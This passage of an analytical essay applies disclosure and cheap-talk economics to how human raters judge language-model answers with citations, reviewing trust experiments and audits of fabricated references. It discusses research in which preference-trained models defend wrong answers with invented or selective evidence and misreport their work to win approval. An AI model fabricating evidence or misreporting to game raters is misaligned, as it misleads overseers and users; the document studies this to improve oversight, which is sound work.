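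Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression, having citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and having random ones instead of relevant ones lowered it by 0.268, so the net effect of random citations was an increase of 0.126 points. Ding and colleagues claim in their abstract that random citations also increased trust, but the only direct comparison they report is between answers without citations and answers whose random citations participants had checked. Trust in the checked answers averaged 7.55, which was not significantly different from 7.73.

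Participants rarely checked the citations. They moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8 per cent), and 114 of the 197 participants who saw citations never did so. Those who did may have seen only a web address, so the share who read a cited page was probably lower.

The low rate of checking makes the penalty for random citations puzzling, because a random citation looked the same as a relevant one until a participant moved the mouse. If only one answer in ten got a check, each check would have had to lower trust by more than two and a half points to bring the average down by 0.268, and an average of 7.55 is not nearly that low. Chance differences between the groups may explain much of the penalty. The regression treated the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes such differences look more certain than they are.

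Participants had less trust in the answers they checked, but this may be because people check answers they already doubt. Participants who discovered a random page did not trust the chatbot's later answers significantly less.

### Sources that contradict a wrong answer

A larger set of controlled comparisons gave a more favourable result. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither, and every participant saw all the combinations.

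| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the participants' accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers. It starts below 50 per cent because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

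Explanations made people agree more with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers by 6.2 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, so people who saw only sources responded, at least in part, to what the sources contained.

This is compatible with the votes on Search Arena, because Miroyan and colleagues measured which answer people liked better, while Kim and colleagues measured whether people accepted an answer. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well Theta had justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Sources raised the average rating for wrong answers from 2.81 to 3.90, even though the same participants accepted wrong answers less often when they came with sources.

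The sources were also unusually helpful. Most were accurate and relevant even when Theta's answer was wrong, so participants could often find the right answer by opening a link. In written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when its sources contradicted its answer. Raters could not do this if a model chose sources to fit its answer, and the experiment did not test invented or carefully selected sources.

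Even with good sources available, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one, and only 45 did so every time they could. Participants opened a source in 318 of 1,232 cases (26 per cent), well above the rate of mouse movements in Ding and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because these participants had a question to answer and not just a level of trust to report.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source got the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time and submitted Theta's wrong answer the other 63 per cent. Those who had sources but did not open them were right 24.2 per cent of the time. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, so clicking may explain only part of this difference. They also took longer, averaging 2.11 minutes per question compared with 1.08 for those who did not click. At those speeds, a rater paid a fixed fee per answer would earn about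 half as much per hour if she opened the sources.

Participants could have spotted some errors without clicking anything. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Three of its twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. Participants still agreed with 69.7 per cent of those answers, even though the explanations gave them grounds to disagree, compared with 83.3 per cent of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. This comparison rests on three questions that may have differed in other ways.

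### Explanations that people cannot check

A rater often has no source to check and lacks the knowledge to follow the argument. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, created this situation with problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some mathematics and science but could rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

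People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4 per cent of right answers and 54.2 per cent of wrong ones. The figures were 74.0 and 58.0 per cent when an explanation argued for the answer, and 67.7 and 46.9 per cent when it argued both for and against. Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided ones really helped people tell right answers from wrong.

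Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8, so it did carry some information. Among the answers people accepted, the share of wrong ones was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3 per cent. Each group also made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the two-sided explanation's advantage of 7.3 points over no explanation could easily be due to chance.

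Explanations may also add little for people who can solve the problem themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) study "error verifiability", their term for how far a justification helps a reader judge whether the answer is correct. In their human experiment, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the justification. With so few students, the difference is too small to show that justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

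### Fabricated references in published research

Experiments last minutes, and the participants have little to lose by being wrong. Scientific publishing offers a test with higher stakes, because an error may embarrass the author for years. Authors, reviewers and editors can all look up a reference before a paper appears.

Two large audits in 2026 searched published work for references to papers that do not exist. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023. They verified 97.1 million references and classified 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, as fabricated. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed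 papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated, according to Topaz in HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles, and on three sites where researchers post papers before or without peer review. Some references match no database entry for innocent reasons, such as a garbled title, so the researchers took the share of unmatched references from before language models were widely used as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27 per cent of references in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computing, and 1.91 per cent on SSRN,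 which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to December, these collections gained about 147,000 fabricated references in 2025.

Both audits found a steep rise in fabricated references, but they disagree widely about how common these are. Topaz and colleagues' totals imply one in 24,000 references, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is about one in 370. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is an average over a period when the rate was rising. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits, also notes that Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a standard identifier. An invented reference may well lack one, so their audit could miss it. Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount, because it would treat any new source of matching errors as fabrication.

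Zhao and colleagues also examined two stages at which someone might have caught non-existent references. Moderators at arXiv turned away papers with unusually many of them, but 78.8 per cent of such references still got through. Checking reference lists is not the moderators' job, so this is weak evidence of how well they would do it. The second stage, journal publication, provides better evidence. The researchers traced 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from the first public draft to the journal version, and 85.3 per cent of the fabricated references were still there, even though the authors had revised the papers and reviewers and editors had read them.

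Expertise in language models has not prevented the problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found non-existent references in nearly 300 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. More than 100 of those papers were in the main proceedings or second-tier "Findings" of a single conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) manually checked 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 were fabricated. One conference had 3 fabricated references in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

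When a fabricated reference reaches print, either nobody looked it up or somebody did and was fooled. The second is becoming more likely. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of non-existent papers because other papers cite them, so a rater who searches for the title of an invented paper may find an entry for it.

However, the audits cannot show how often people check, because they count only the fabricated references that remained, and nobody knows how many the authors removed before submission. Published papers contain far fewer fabricated references than language models produce from memory, but many authors don't get their references from a language model. Papers by larger teams had fewer fabricated references, which could mean that co-authors catch them or that small teams rely more on AI.

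The findings are even harder to apply to paid raters. Reviewers mainly judge whether research is sound and important, and many would not think it their job to look up each reference. A developer can tell raters to open every link and pay them for the time, or can give them a long answer and a few minutes to judge it. Raters' reputations also don't depend on the answers they approve. Raters could therefore check much more or much less than reviewers do. Both audits also checked only whether sources exist, so they don't measure how often readers notice that a real source fails to support a claim.

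### What such ratings reward

A rater who never opens a link rates an invented reference the same as a real one, so training a model on her ratings cannot teach it to prefer real references. The experiments suggest that ratings of the justification are especially poor at distinguishing good evidence from bad. When Theta gave an explanation without sources, Kim and colleagues' participants rated the quality of its justification at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Without an explanation or sources, the ratings were below 3. A model trained on these ratings would gain almost three points by explaining its answer, with practically no difference between right and wrong answers.

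Ratings of helpfulness can favour one-sided evidence in the same way. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0 per cent of the explanations that argued only for the answer and 72.4 per cent of those that argued for and against it, although they judged the answers slightly more accurately with the two-sided explanations. Another model had written both kinds of explanation afterwards, so neither kind recorded how the AI had reached its answer.

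The Search Arena coefficients suggest how training could pass on such preferences. Suppose a reward model learned the coefficients exactly and training used β = 4 in the formula given earlier. If one answer in ten is initially a unit ahead of the rest in supporting citations, training raises that share to 25.8 per cent. If the additional citations are irrelevant, the share rises to 24.9 per cent. This calculation treats a correlation as a cause, but a reward model does much the same, because it learns whatever predicts the votes.

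In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that such training taught their model to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and that it won approval for more of them. For the model to learn this, defences with convincing evidence, real or not, only had to earn higher predicted ratings than defences without it.

Later research has tested parts of this result on other models. Zhu and colleagues followed a small open model, Tulu3.1-8B, through several stages of training and used other language models as raters. They looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that a rater had accepted when it saw only the answer. Raters that also read the model's justification caught 71.7 per cent of these errors before the model was trained on preferences between answers, and 60.2 per cent afterwards. The researchers suspect that preference training made the justifications for wrong answers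 more fluent and removed signs of the errors.

This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding, but it is not a full replication because no humans judged the answers. The training also made the model more accurate, which alone may have made the remaining errors harder to catch. The same problem affects Zhu and colleagues' comparison of seven models, in which the more accurate models tended to give justifications that were less useful for catching errors.

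Zhu and colleagues also tried to repair the justifications without changing the answers. Rewriting them in a simpler, more formal or more orderly style did not consistently help the raters, and neither did making the least confident answers sound less certain. Raters did better on factual questions when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text. Their scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgment.

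## How fabrication and missing checks change the disclosure model

A citation that nobody opens looks like hard evidence, but it may prove no more than the sentence "I have checked this carefully". The argument for treating it as cheap talk has three premises:

1. A wrong answer can carry the same nominal evidence as a right one.
2. Producing that evidence costs the model nothing.
3. The rater does not check it.

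If all three premises hold, nominal evidence meets the definition of cheap talk. The earlier proof about a rater who can only approve or reject then applies to citations and test reports as well as assurances, so none of them can affect her decision. But each premise is true of only some evidence.

### Where the premises hold

A wrong answer can include anything the model writes itself, such as a reference from memory or a claim that 20 tests passed, but it can't include a valid Lean proof of a false statement. If only the system can write to the log, it also can't include a log entry for a test that never ran. A wrong answer can still include a real quotation, as the clerk's did with clause 9.

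Producing evidence always takes some effort, but that effort makes the evidence credible only if it is greater for wrong answers than for right ones. With a model that can fabricate sources, wrong answers can take less effort to support. To cite a real source, the model may have to search and read several pages, and sometimes it will find nothing, whereas it can invent a source in one line. Training that rewarded speed would therefore favour fabrication.

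In the experiments on checking, some people opened sources, but most sources went unopened. If nobody checks a piece of evidence, it is cheap talk, even when checking would be easy. If the rater doesn't multiply 83 by 97 to confirm that the product is 8051, the model could just as well give 81 and 99 as the factors. The check also has to be able to expose the problem, and just opening a link doesn't show whether the page supports the claim.

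### How much the evidence still proves

The premises can therefore be partly true, and the rater needs to know how much the evidence is still worth. Let half of all answers be right, and let a share e of right answers and a share f of wrong ones carry nominal evidence. By Bayes' rule, an answer with evidence is right with probability

e / (e + f),

and an answer without it is right with probability (1 − e) / (2 − e − f). Suppose that e is 0.8, as in the earlier example where some right answers had no evidence. With the same payoffs as before, the rater needs a probability of two-thirds, so f can be at most 0.4.

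| Share of wrong answers with evidence (f) | Chance of being right, with evidence | Chance of being right, without evidence | Most the rater can earn per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 17% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 67% | 25% | 0 |
| 60% | 57% | 33% | 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The top row is the disclosure model and the bottom row is cheap talk. At f = 0.8, an answer has an even chance of being right with or without evidence. But the evidence is already useless to the rater at f = 0.4, because her losses on wrong answers cancel her gains on right ones.

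Checking moves her back up the table. Suppose every item of evidence gets a check that exposes a fake with probability d and never rejects a real item. If all the evidence for wrong answers is fake, a share f(1 − d) of wrong answers get past the check, so f(1 − d) replaces f in the formula. At f = 0.8, the check has to catch at least half of the fakes to bring this share down to 0.4 or less.

The required d is higher if the model also fabricates evidence for right answers that lack it. If every answer without real evidence gets a fake, the check passes 0.8 + 0.2(1 − d) of right answers and 1 − d of wrong ones. The share of right answers that pass is at least double the share of wrong ones only if d is at least 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

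Genuine but misleading evidence is a bigger problem. Suppose that 80 per cent of wrong answers carry evidence, and that half of this evidence is genuine, like the quotation of clause 9. Even a perfect check for fakes would miss the genuine half, which accompanies 40 per cent of all wrong answers. The rater would have to catch every fake just to reach two-thirds.

### When exaggeration has a price

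In the models so far, faking evidence was either costless or impossible. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Navin Kartik studies the cases in between, where a sender can misreport but bears a cost that grows with the size of the lie. The cost may come from the risk of a penalty, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. A parameter k scales this cost, and at k = 0 the model is Crawford and Sobel's cheap talk.

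The builder from the earlier example knows the right budget for a job. If he wants the client to exceed it by 0.25, cheap talk conveys nothing. Now suppose a false report carries a penalty for him of k times the square of the distance between his report and the truth, with k = 1. In the equilibrium that Kartik describes, he reports 0.74 when the right budget is 0.50. The client expects this exaggeration and sets the budget at 0.50. He incurs the penalty without deceiving her, but an honest report of 0.50 would leave him worse off, because she would assume he was exaggerating and set the budget at 0.28.

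Builders cannot report more than the maximum of 1, so every builder whose right budget is above 0.66 reports 1. The client cannot tell these builders apart and sets a budget of 0.83 for all of them. A higher cost of exaggeration, k, shrinks this group but never eliminates it. The client learns the exact right budget only if it is below 0.12 when k = 0.1, and below 0.90 when k = 4. The highest claims are therefore the least informative, and the best job gets a smaller budget than it deserves because other builders can make the same report.

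Kartik then lets the sender stay silent or be vague without penalty. The receiver treats silence as the worst case, as in the unravelling argument. As k becomes very large, the sender tells the truth and the receiver learns everything. As k approaches zero, every type of sender makes the highest claim and the receiver learns nothing. The classic disclosure and cheap-talk models are therefore both limiting cases of this one.

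Fabrication hurts the rater more when she must either approve or reject each answer. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the model, each fabrication carries a penalty of c, and real evidence still carries none. If c is above 1, the model never fabricates, and the rater earns 0.40 per answer, as in the top row of the table. If c is below 1, she cannot approve every answer with evidence, because the model would then fabricate evidence for every wrong answer. In an equilibrium where evidence sometimes succeeds, she approves a share c of the answers that include it, which leaves the model indifferent about fabricating. The model fabricates evidence for 40 per cent of wrong answers, which leaves her indifferent about approving. She therefore earns nothing on average, whether c is 0.1 or 0.9. A penalty below 1 gets more right answers approved, but also enough wrong ones to cancel the benefit to her.

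Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, examines the case where c is close to zero. In what he calls weakly verified disclosure, each piece of evidence claims to rule out one possibility, and the sender can fabricate it at little risk because verification rarely catches a lie. The sender otherwise cares very little about the truth. The results stay close to those of cheap talk, so in the approval example a tiny c leads to almost no approvals.

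A small cost of fabricating evidence can still make fragile communication more robust. The think tank in the earlier example was indifferent between recommending either reform, so it had no reason to base its choice on the truth. If recommending the first reform requires evidence that the second is bad, a think tank that knows the second is good would have to fake that evidence, and even a slight cost gives it a reason not to. Barton proves that such costs make a large class of cheap-talk equilibria robust to small private quirks in the sender's preferences.

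### Tests that an agent can falsify

If the rater can commit to a rule in advance, even a modest cost of fabrication, c, helps her. If she approves only a share c of the answers that carry evidence, the model gains nothing by fabricating. Wrong answers then come without evidence, and she earns 0.4c per answer, or 0.12 at c = 0.3. The rule is hard to keep because she has to reject some answers that she now knows are right.

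Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, solve a richer version of this problem. Their main example is a car maker that fits its cars with a device that reduces emissions only during official tests. An agent who wants approval can secretly alter what goes into a test, and a bigger alteration costs more. The test designer wants the receiver to approve only cases that meet a standard. The test only needs to report "approve" or "reject", so the receiver never learns which cases she rejected by chance.

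In one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's illustrations, quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between −3 and 2, and the receiver wants to approve every case of quality 0 or higher. The sender gains 1 from approval but loses γ(t − s)/(1 + t − s) by making quality s look like a higher quality t, where γ sets the scale of the loss. With γ = 2, the best test has a pass mark of 1. Making a case of quality 0 look like a 1 loses the sender exactly what approval gains, so the sender is just willing to do it, but not for any worse case. The sender therefore falsifies cases between 0 and 1 to reach the mark, and the receiver approves exactly the cases she wants. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test must rely on it.

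When falsification takes less effort, errors become unavoidable. With γ = 1.3, a case of quality 0 could reach even the highest possible pass mark with an effort of only 0.87, so some bad cases would gain by cheating. The best test removes their incentive to cheat by approving a few of them without falsification, up to 13 per cent of those just below the standard. With γ = 1, it must also reject a fifth of the good cases. As γ falls to zero, the test becomes uninformative.

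A rater could copy this by demanding more evidence than a right answer needs. But if her ratings also train the model, she would be rewarding it for adding fake evidence to right answers, and it could learn to do the same on other questions. A higher pass mark therefore makes more sense for a one-off decision than for training.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a receiver who can observe how the agent falsifies. The test can then make good results count for less the more the agent falsifies, which deters falsification even when nothing else does. This helps most when there is little else to deter the agent, and when there is nothing else, it is the only way to get useful information. An authentic record of a language model's searches and test runs could play a similar role.

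### Whether honesty training is a lying cost

Developers also try to discourage fabrication by training models to be honest. A penalty for fabrication lowers the reward r in the earlier formula for training, which makes fabrication rarer, as a lying cost would. But graders have to recognise fakes to penalise them. If they cannot tell an invented reference from a real one, they can only mark down both, which makes neither more credible. The expected penalty, which depends on how often graders check, also has to outweigh the approval that the fake would win.

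Training might instead stop the model from fabricating evidence in some situations, regardless of the reward. This would work more like hard evidence than like a penalty, because fabrication would be impossible for some wrong answers. Suppose that training blocks fabrication for a share h of wrong answers and that all the others come with fabricated evidence. With e still at 0.8, evidence becomes useful to the rater once h exceeds 0.6, and her earnings keep rising as h increases further. Training that blocks fabrication in most cases would therefore help her more than a moderate penalty applied equally to all cases.

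Measurements of current models do not settle which description fits. Claude Opus 4.8, which often declined to supply a reference in Topaz and colleagues' study, looks like a model that sometimes will not fabricate. A 30 per cent cut, like the one OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol's misreports of its work, would lower f from 0.8 to 0.56. That is not enough for the rater, though the same cut would be enough if f started at 0.5. Neither finding isolates the effect of honesty training, because these models differ from others in many ways.

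Even a sincere aversion to lying does not always help communication. Barton gives his nearly indifferent sender a small dislike of false statements, equally strong for every lie in a given situation. This protects a cheap-talk equilibrium only if the sender lies in just one situation, or if just one of its messages is ever a lie. In more complicated equilibria, the sender has to tell one particular lie and avoid the others, and a uniform dislike of lying gives it no reason to prefer that lie.

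Concern for the receiver can backfire too. In another of Barton's examples, a salesperson knows whether a customer needs a cheap product, an expensive one or neither. If the salesperson doesn't care about the customer, sales talk can be informative, but only if a customer who needs neither sometimes ends up with the expensive product. A salesperson who cares slightly would rather steer that customer to the cheap product, because the mistake costs less. Recommendations of the cheap product then become unreliable, and no persuasive equilibrium exists. These results show that a little honesty or kindness is not automatically better than none, but they concern very small preferences that only break ties, so they are not an argument against strong honesty training.

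### Silence and scepticism

With hard evidence, a lack of evidence counts against an answer. In the table, an answer without evidence is right 17 per cent of the time when nothing is fake and 50 per cent of the time when fakes are as common as real evidence. A lack of evidence can even become a good sign. If 90 per cent of wrong answers carried evidence and only 80 per cent of right ones did, an answer without any would have a two-thirds chance of being right, compared with 47 per cent for an answer with evidence. That could happen if a model added citations mainly to answers that looked weak. The pattern would not last under training, because a model that was rewarded for leaving out citations would soon leave them out of wrong answers too.

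Fabrication also makes silence more damaging for honest senders. A model that invents sources can always cite something, so answers without sources increasingly come from models that report finding nothing. A rater who keeps marking down silence then penalises the more candid models.

Scepticism about silence also no longer reveals which answers are right. In the earlier case, where three-quarters of all answers were right, a rater who rejected everything without proof earned 3/4 per answer, because only right answers could come with proof. If the model can just as easily attach something that looks like proof to wrong answers, and nobody checks it, her demand for proof trains the model to do so every time. She then approves everything and earns only 1/4 per answer. If only half of the answers are right, she loses half a point per answer.

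She has to be sceptical of the evidence too, and give a citation no credit until somebody has checked it. This protects her from being misled, but she also loses whatever she could have learned from the real citations, so on its own it returns her to the babbling equilibrium.

### What commitment changes

In all these models, the sender chooses its message after learning the truth. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender instead commits in advance to a rule linking messages to the truth, and the receiver knows the rule.

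Suppose that half of all answers are right, that the rater cannot check citations, and that the model can commit to citing a source for every right answer and for half of the wrong ones. An answer with a citation then has a two-thirds chance of being right, so the rater approves it, and she approves 75 per cent of answers overall. Without commitment, the model would also add citations to the other wrong answers, so citations would not help her distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and she would approve none.

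With hard evidence, commitment does the opposite. Suppose every answer comes with real proof of whether it is right or wrong, which the model can show or withhold. Without commitment, a sceptical rater learns which answers are right, and half of them win approval. A committed model could promise to prove half of its wrong answers wrong and show no proof for the rest of its answers. An answer shown without proof would then have a two-thirds chance of being right, and 75 per cent of all answers would again win approval. The rater's payoff would fall from half a point per answer to zero.

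Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested these opposite predictions on 384 students at New York University. In each round, a ball was drawn from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. The sender first chose a public rule setting the message for each colour, then saw the ball and could secretly change the message. The original rule still applied with a fixed probability of 20, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the group. Some senders could name either colour whatever the ball was, while others could only name the true colour or send a blank message.

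The researchers measured how much the messages revealed, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), using the correlation between the ball's colour and an ideal receiver's guess.

| Type of message | Rule holds 20% of the time | Rule holds 80% of the time | Rule always holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable, predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Verifiable, observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Unverifiable, predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
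| Unverifiable, observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, greater commitment made verifiable messages reveal less and unverifiable messages reveal more. The same pattern appeared within the groups whose rule held 80 per cent of the time. With unverifiable messages, the score fell from 0.43 for the senders' public rules to 0.02 for what they switched to after seeing the ball. With verifiable messages, it rose from 0.83 to 0.99.

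The sizes of the effects fit the theory less well. With full commitment, verifiable and unverifiable messages should have revealed the same amount, but verifiable ones revealed more than twice as much. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders chose their public rule as if they had no commitment. These senders revealed too much when they could not lie and too little when they could. The researchers see this as a new reason to make misreporting difficult, since verifiability helped even where, in theory, it should have made no difference.

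A deployed model has a kind of fixed rule because its parameters usually stay the same between conversations, but that is not enough for commitment in this sense. The receivers in the experiment saw the sender's rule, while a rater sees one justification at a time. She would need to know e and f for the kind of question she is judging, and published fabrication rates give only a rough idea of them.

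The committed sender also considers how much the receiver will trust it when choosing its whole rule, but training on ratings rewards one response at a time. If a fake citation helps one wrong answer win approval, training makes such citations more common, even though raters who discover this will eventually discount all of them. This resembles the stage of the experiment when senders abandoned their promises after seeing the ball. A developer comes closer to commitment by building a restriction into the software, as DeepMind did with GopherCite's quotations, and letting outsiders confirm it is there.

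In some games, a sender can do as well without commitment as with it. Emir Kamenica and Xiao Lin showed that in typical cheap-talk games, this is possible only if at least one of the sender's best rules involves no randomness. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) cites their result and proves a similar one for verifiable messages. The rule in the approval example is random because it treats identical wrong answers differently, so a model that can't commit to it cannot expect the same success.

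### When a justification contains both kinds

Most justifications combine evidence and assertion, as the clerk's did. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) shows how the two work together when the evidence is genuine. Hard evidence divides the possibilities into groups, and cheap talk can then convey information within each group.

In his example, half of the job applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. Each applicant values a finance job at 2, an accounting job at 1 and rejection at 0. The firm gains 1 by putting a skilled applicant in the right job and loses 2 on any other hire. Both kinds of skilled applicant have the same degree, which doesn't state their field.

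The degree alone leaves the firm with an even chance of choosing the wrong department, so it would reject the applicant. The firm also can't rely on a claim to be an accountant without the degree, because unskilled applicants can make it too. But the degree and the claim can work together. Analysts show the degree and ask for finance, while accountants show it and ask for accounting half the time and finance the other half. A request for accounting then comes only from accountants, and the firm grants it. A request for finance comes from an analyst two-thirds of the time, so the firm is willing to grant half of these. Both requests are worth 1 to the applicant, so accountants are willing to split between them.

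The talk is credible only because the degree keeps unskilled applicants out. If anybody could forge a degree and the firm did not check, the game would revert to pure cheap talk, and the firm would reject everyone. Fabrication therefore also undermines the talk that accompanies the evidence. A model's remark that a source "bears directly on this case" might help a rater choose between several real sources, but she learns nothing from it if the sources may be invented.

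Wu also finds that evidence can affect the outcome even when nobody presents it. Some equilibria of his first game are worse for skilled applicants than others. If accountants also have a certificate that proves their field, those worse equilibria disappear, because an accountant who expected less than 1 could present the certificate.

### Raters who believe what they read

Unchecked evidence proves no more than cheap talk, but some raters will believe it anyway. When 80 per cent of both right and wrong answers carry evidence, a rater who approves every answer with evidence loses 0.4 per answer on average. A rater who gives unchecked evidence no credit rejects every answer and earns nothing. Only the first rater is misled, while the second just misses the 0.4 she could have earned if no evidence were fake.

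People in experiments often fall between these two. Fréchette and colleagues, reviewing earlier laboratory work, report that receivers tend to trust cheap talk too much and, when messages are verifiable, are often not sceptical enough about silence. Both mistakes favour a sender with something to hide.

Credulity limits exaggeration in some settings. Kartik shows that a chance of meeting a credulous receiver affects the sender in much the same way as a lying cost. If a builder reported 1 to a client who believed him, she would set a budget of 1, which is more than he wants for a small job. He does best to report the true figure plus 0.25, because she then sets the budget he prefers. Most of the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested reported in this way, as if to a credulous receiver.

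A sender that wants approval faces no such limit, because more approval is always better for it. Suppose that 30 per cent of raters are credulous and the rest reject everything they haven't checked. Adding a fake citation then raises a wrong answer's chance of approval from zero to 30 per cent. If one wrong answer in ten carried such a citation at first, training on the average rating with β = 4 would raise the share to 27 per cent. The careful raters protect themselves, but they do not remove the reward for fabrication, because they reject the answer with or without the citation.

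## What checking a few claims achieves

A rater can remove some of the reward for fabrication by opening a few sources and penalising the model when one is fake. This spot check tells her whether the items she checked are genuine. It may also make the model less likely to fabricate the other claims in the justification, but only if the penalty for a detected fake is large enough.

### The price of getting caught

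Suppose that an answer needs a source and the model has none. If the model admits this, it gets 0. If it invents a source, it gets 1 when the rater approves the answer unchecked and −3 when she checks and finds the fake. If she checks a share a of all items, chosen at random, an invented source is worth

(1 − a) × 1 + a × (−3) = 1 − 4a

on average, so fabrication stops paying once she checks more than a quarter of the items. The clerk's justification has four parts that she can check: the quotation, the citation, the test result and the calculation. If one of them is fake, a single random check has exactly a one-quarter chance of finding it, and two checks have a one-half chance.

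The heavier the penalty, the fewer items she has to check. If the model loses L when it is caught, she has to check more than 1/(1 + L) of the items, which is one in ten for L = 9. But if she merely rejects the answers she catches, L is 0 and she would have to check everything, because the model would have got nothing for admitting that it had no source and so loses nothing by claiming one.

Without a penalty, occasional detection may not help the rater. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) finds that a sender that commits to a rule in advance responds to rare detection by lying more, leaving both sides' payoffs unchanged. In the earlier example of commitment, the model fabricated a source for half of its wrong answers. If checks caught a quarter of the fakes, it could fabricate sources for two-thirds of its wrong answers and just as many would get through. The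 rater would gain only if checks caught more than half of the fakes.

Lie detection achieves more when the sender's and receiver's interests partly align. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) shows that even a small chance of exposing a lie can then make complete honesty an equilibrium. A model whose objective is approval for every answer, right or wrong, does not meet this condition.

The penalty also has to apply only to fake citations. A reward model that is given only the text of an answer may penalize real citations too, which would train the language model to cite less often. A developer can avoid this by applying the penalty directly to the answer that failed the check. When a user like the clerk discovers a fake citation, it deters future ones only if the developer learns of it.

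### Why a rater may stop checking

Checking takes time, and the rater will find no fakes if it deters the model from fabricating evidence. Suppose that half of all answers are right, that every right answer has real evidence, and that each check reduces the rater's payoff by 0.2. Approving a wrong answer still reduces it by 2, so checking is worthwhile only if at least one item of evidence in ten is fake. The share of fakes reaches that level when the model fabricates evidence for one wrong answer in nine. Out of 1,800 answers, for example, 900 are right and have real evidence, and 100 of the 900 wrong answers have fake evidence, so 100 of the 1,000 items of evidence are fake.

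In equilibrium, the model fabricates evidence for one wrong answer in nine, and she checks a quarter of the evidence she sees. If the model fabricated less often, she would do better to stop checking, and the model would then gain by fabricating more. She earns about 0.39 per answer, compared with 0.5 if she knew without checking which answers were right.

In this equilibrium, a heavier penalty does not reduce fabrication. With L = 9, she would check only one item in ten, but the model would still fabricate evidence for one wrong answer in nine, because that share depends on what a check costs her and what it saves. A lower cost per check does reduce fabrication. At a cost of 0.02, the share would fall to one in 99.

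Peer reviewers face a similar problem. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.2 million references in papers from eight leading computer science conferences and confirmed 739 as invalid, or about one in 3,000. In its survey of 94 researchers, 76.7 per cent of the reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Invalid references were so rare that most of these reviewers would have found none even if they had checked.

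Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, analyse a richer game in which the receiver can pay to learn whether a claim is a lie. In the equilibrium that is best for her, the information from inspections is worth exactly what they cost, so she benefits only because inspections deter lying. The rater here also benefits only from deterrence. She would still earn 0.39 if she approved all the evidence unchecked, but only while the model behaved as if she were checking. Sadakane and Tam also show that some lying has to continue, because a receiver who never met a lie would never inspect.

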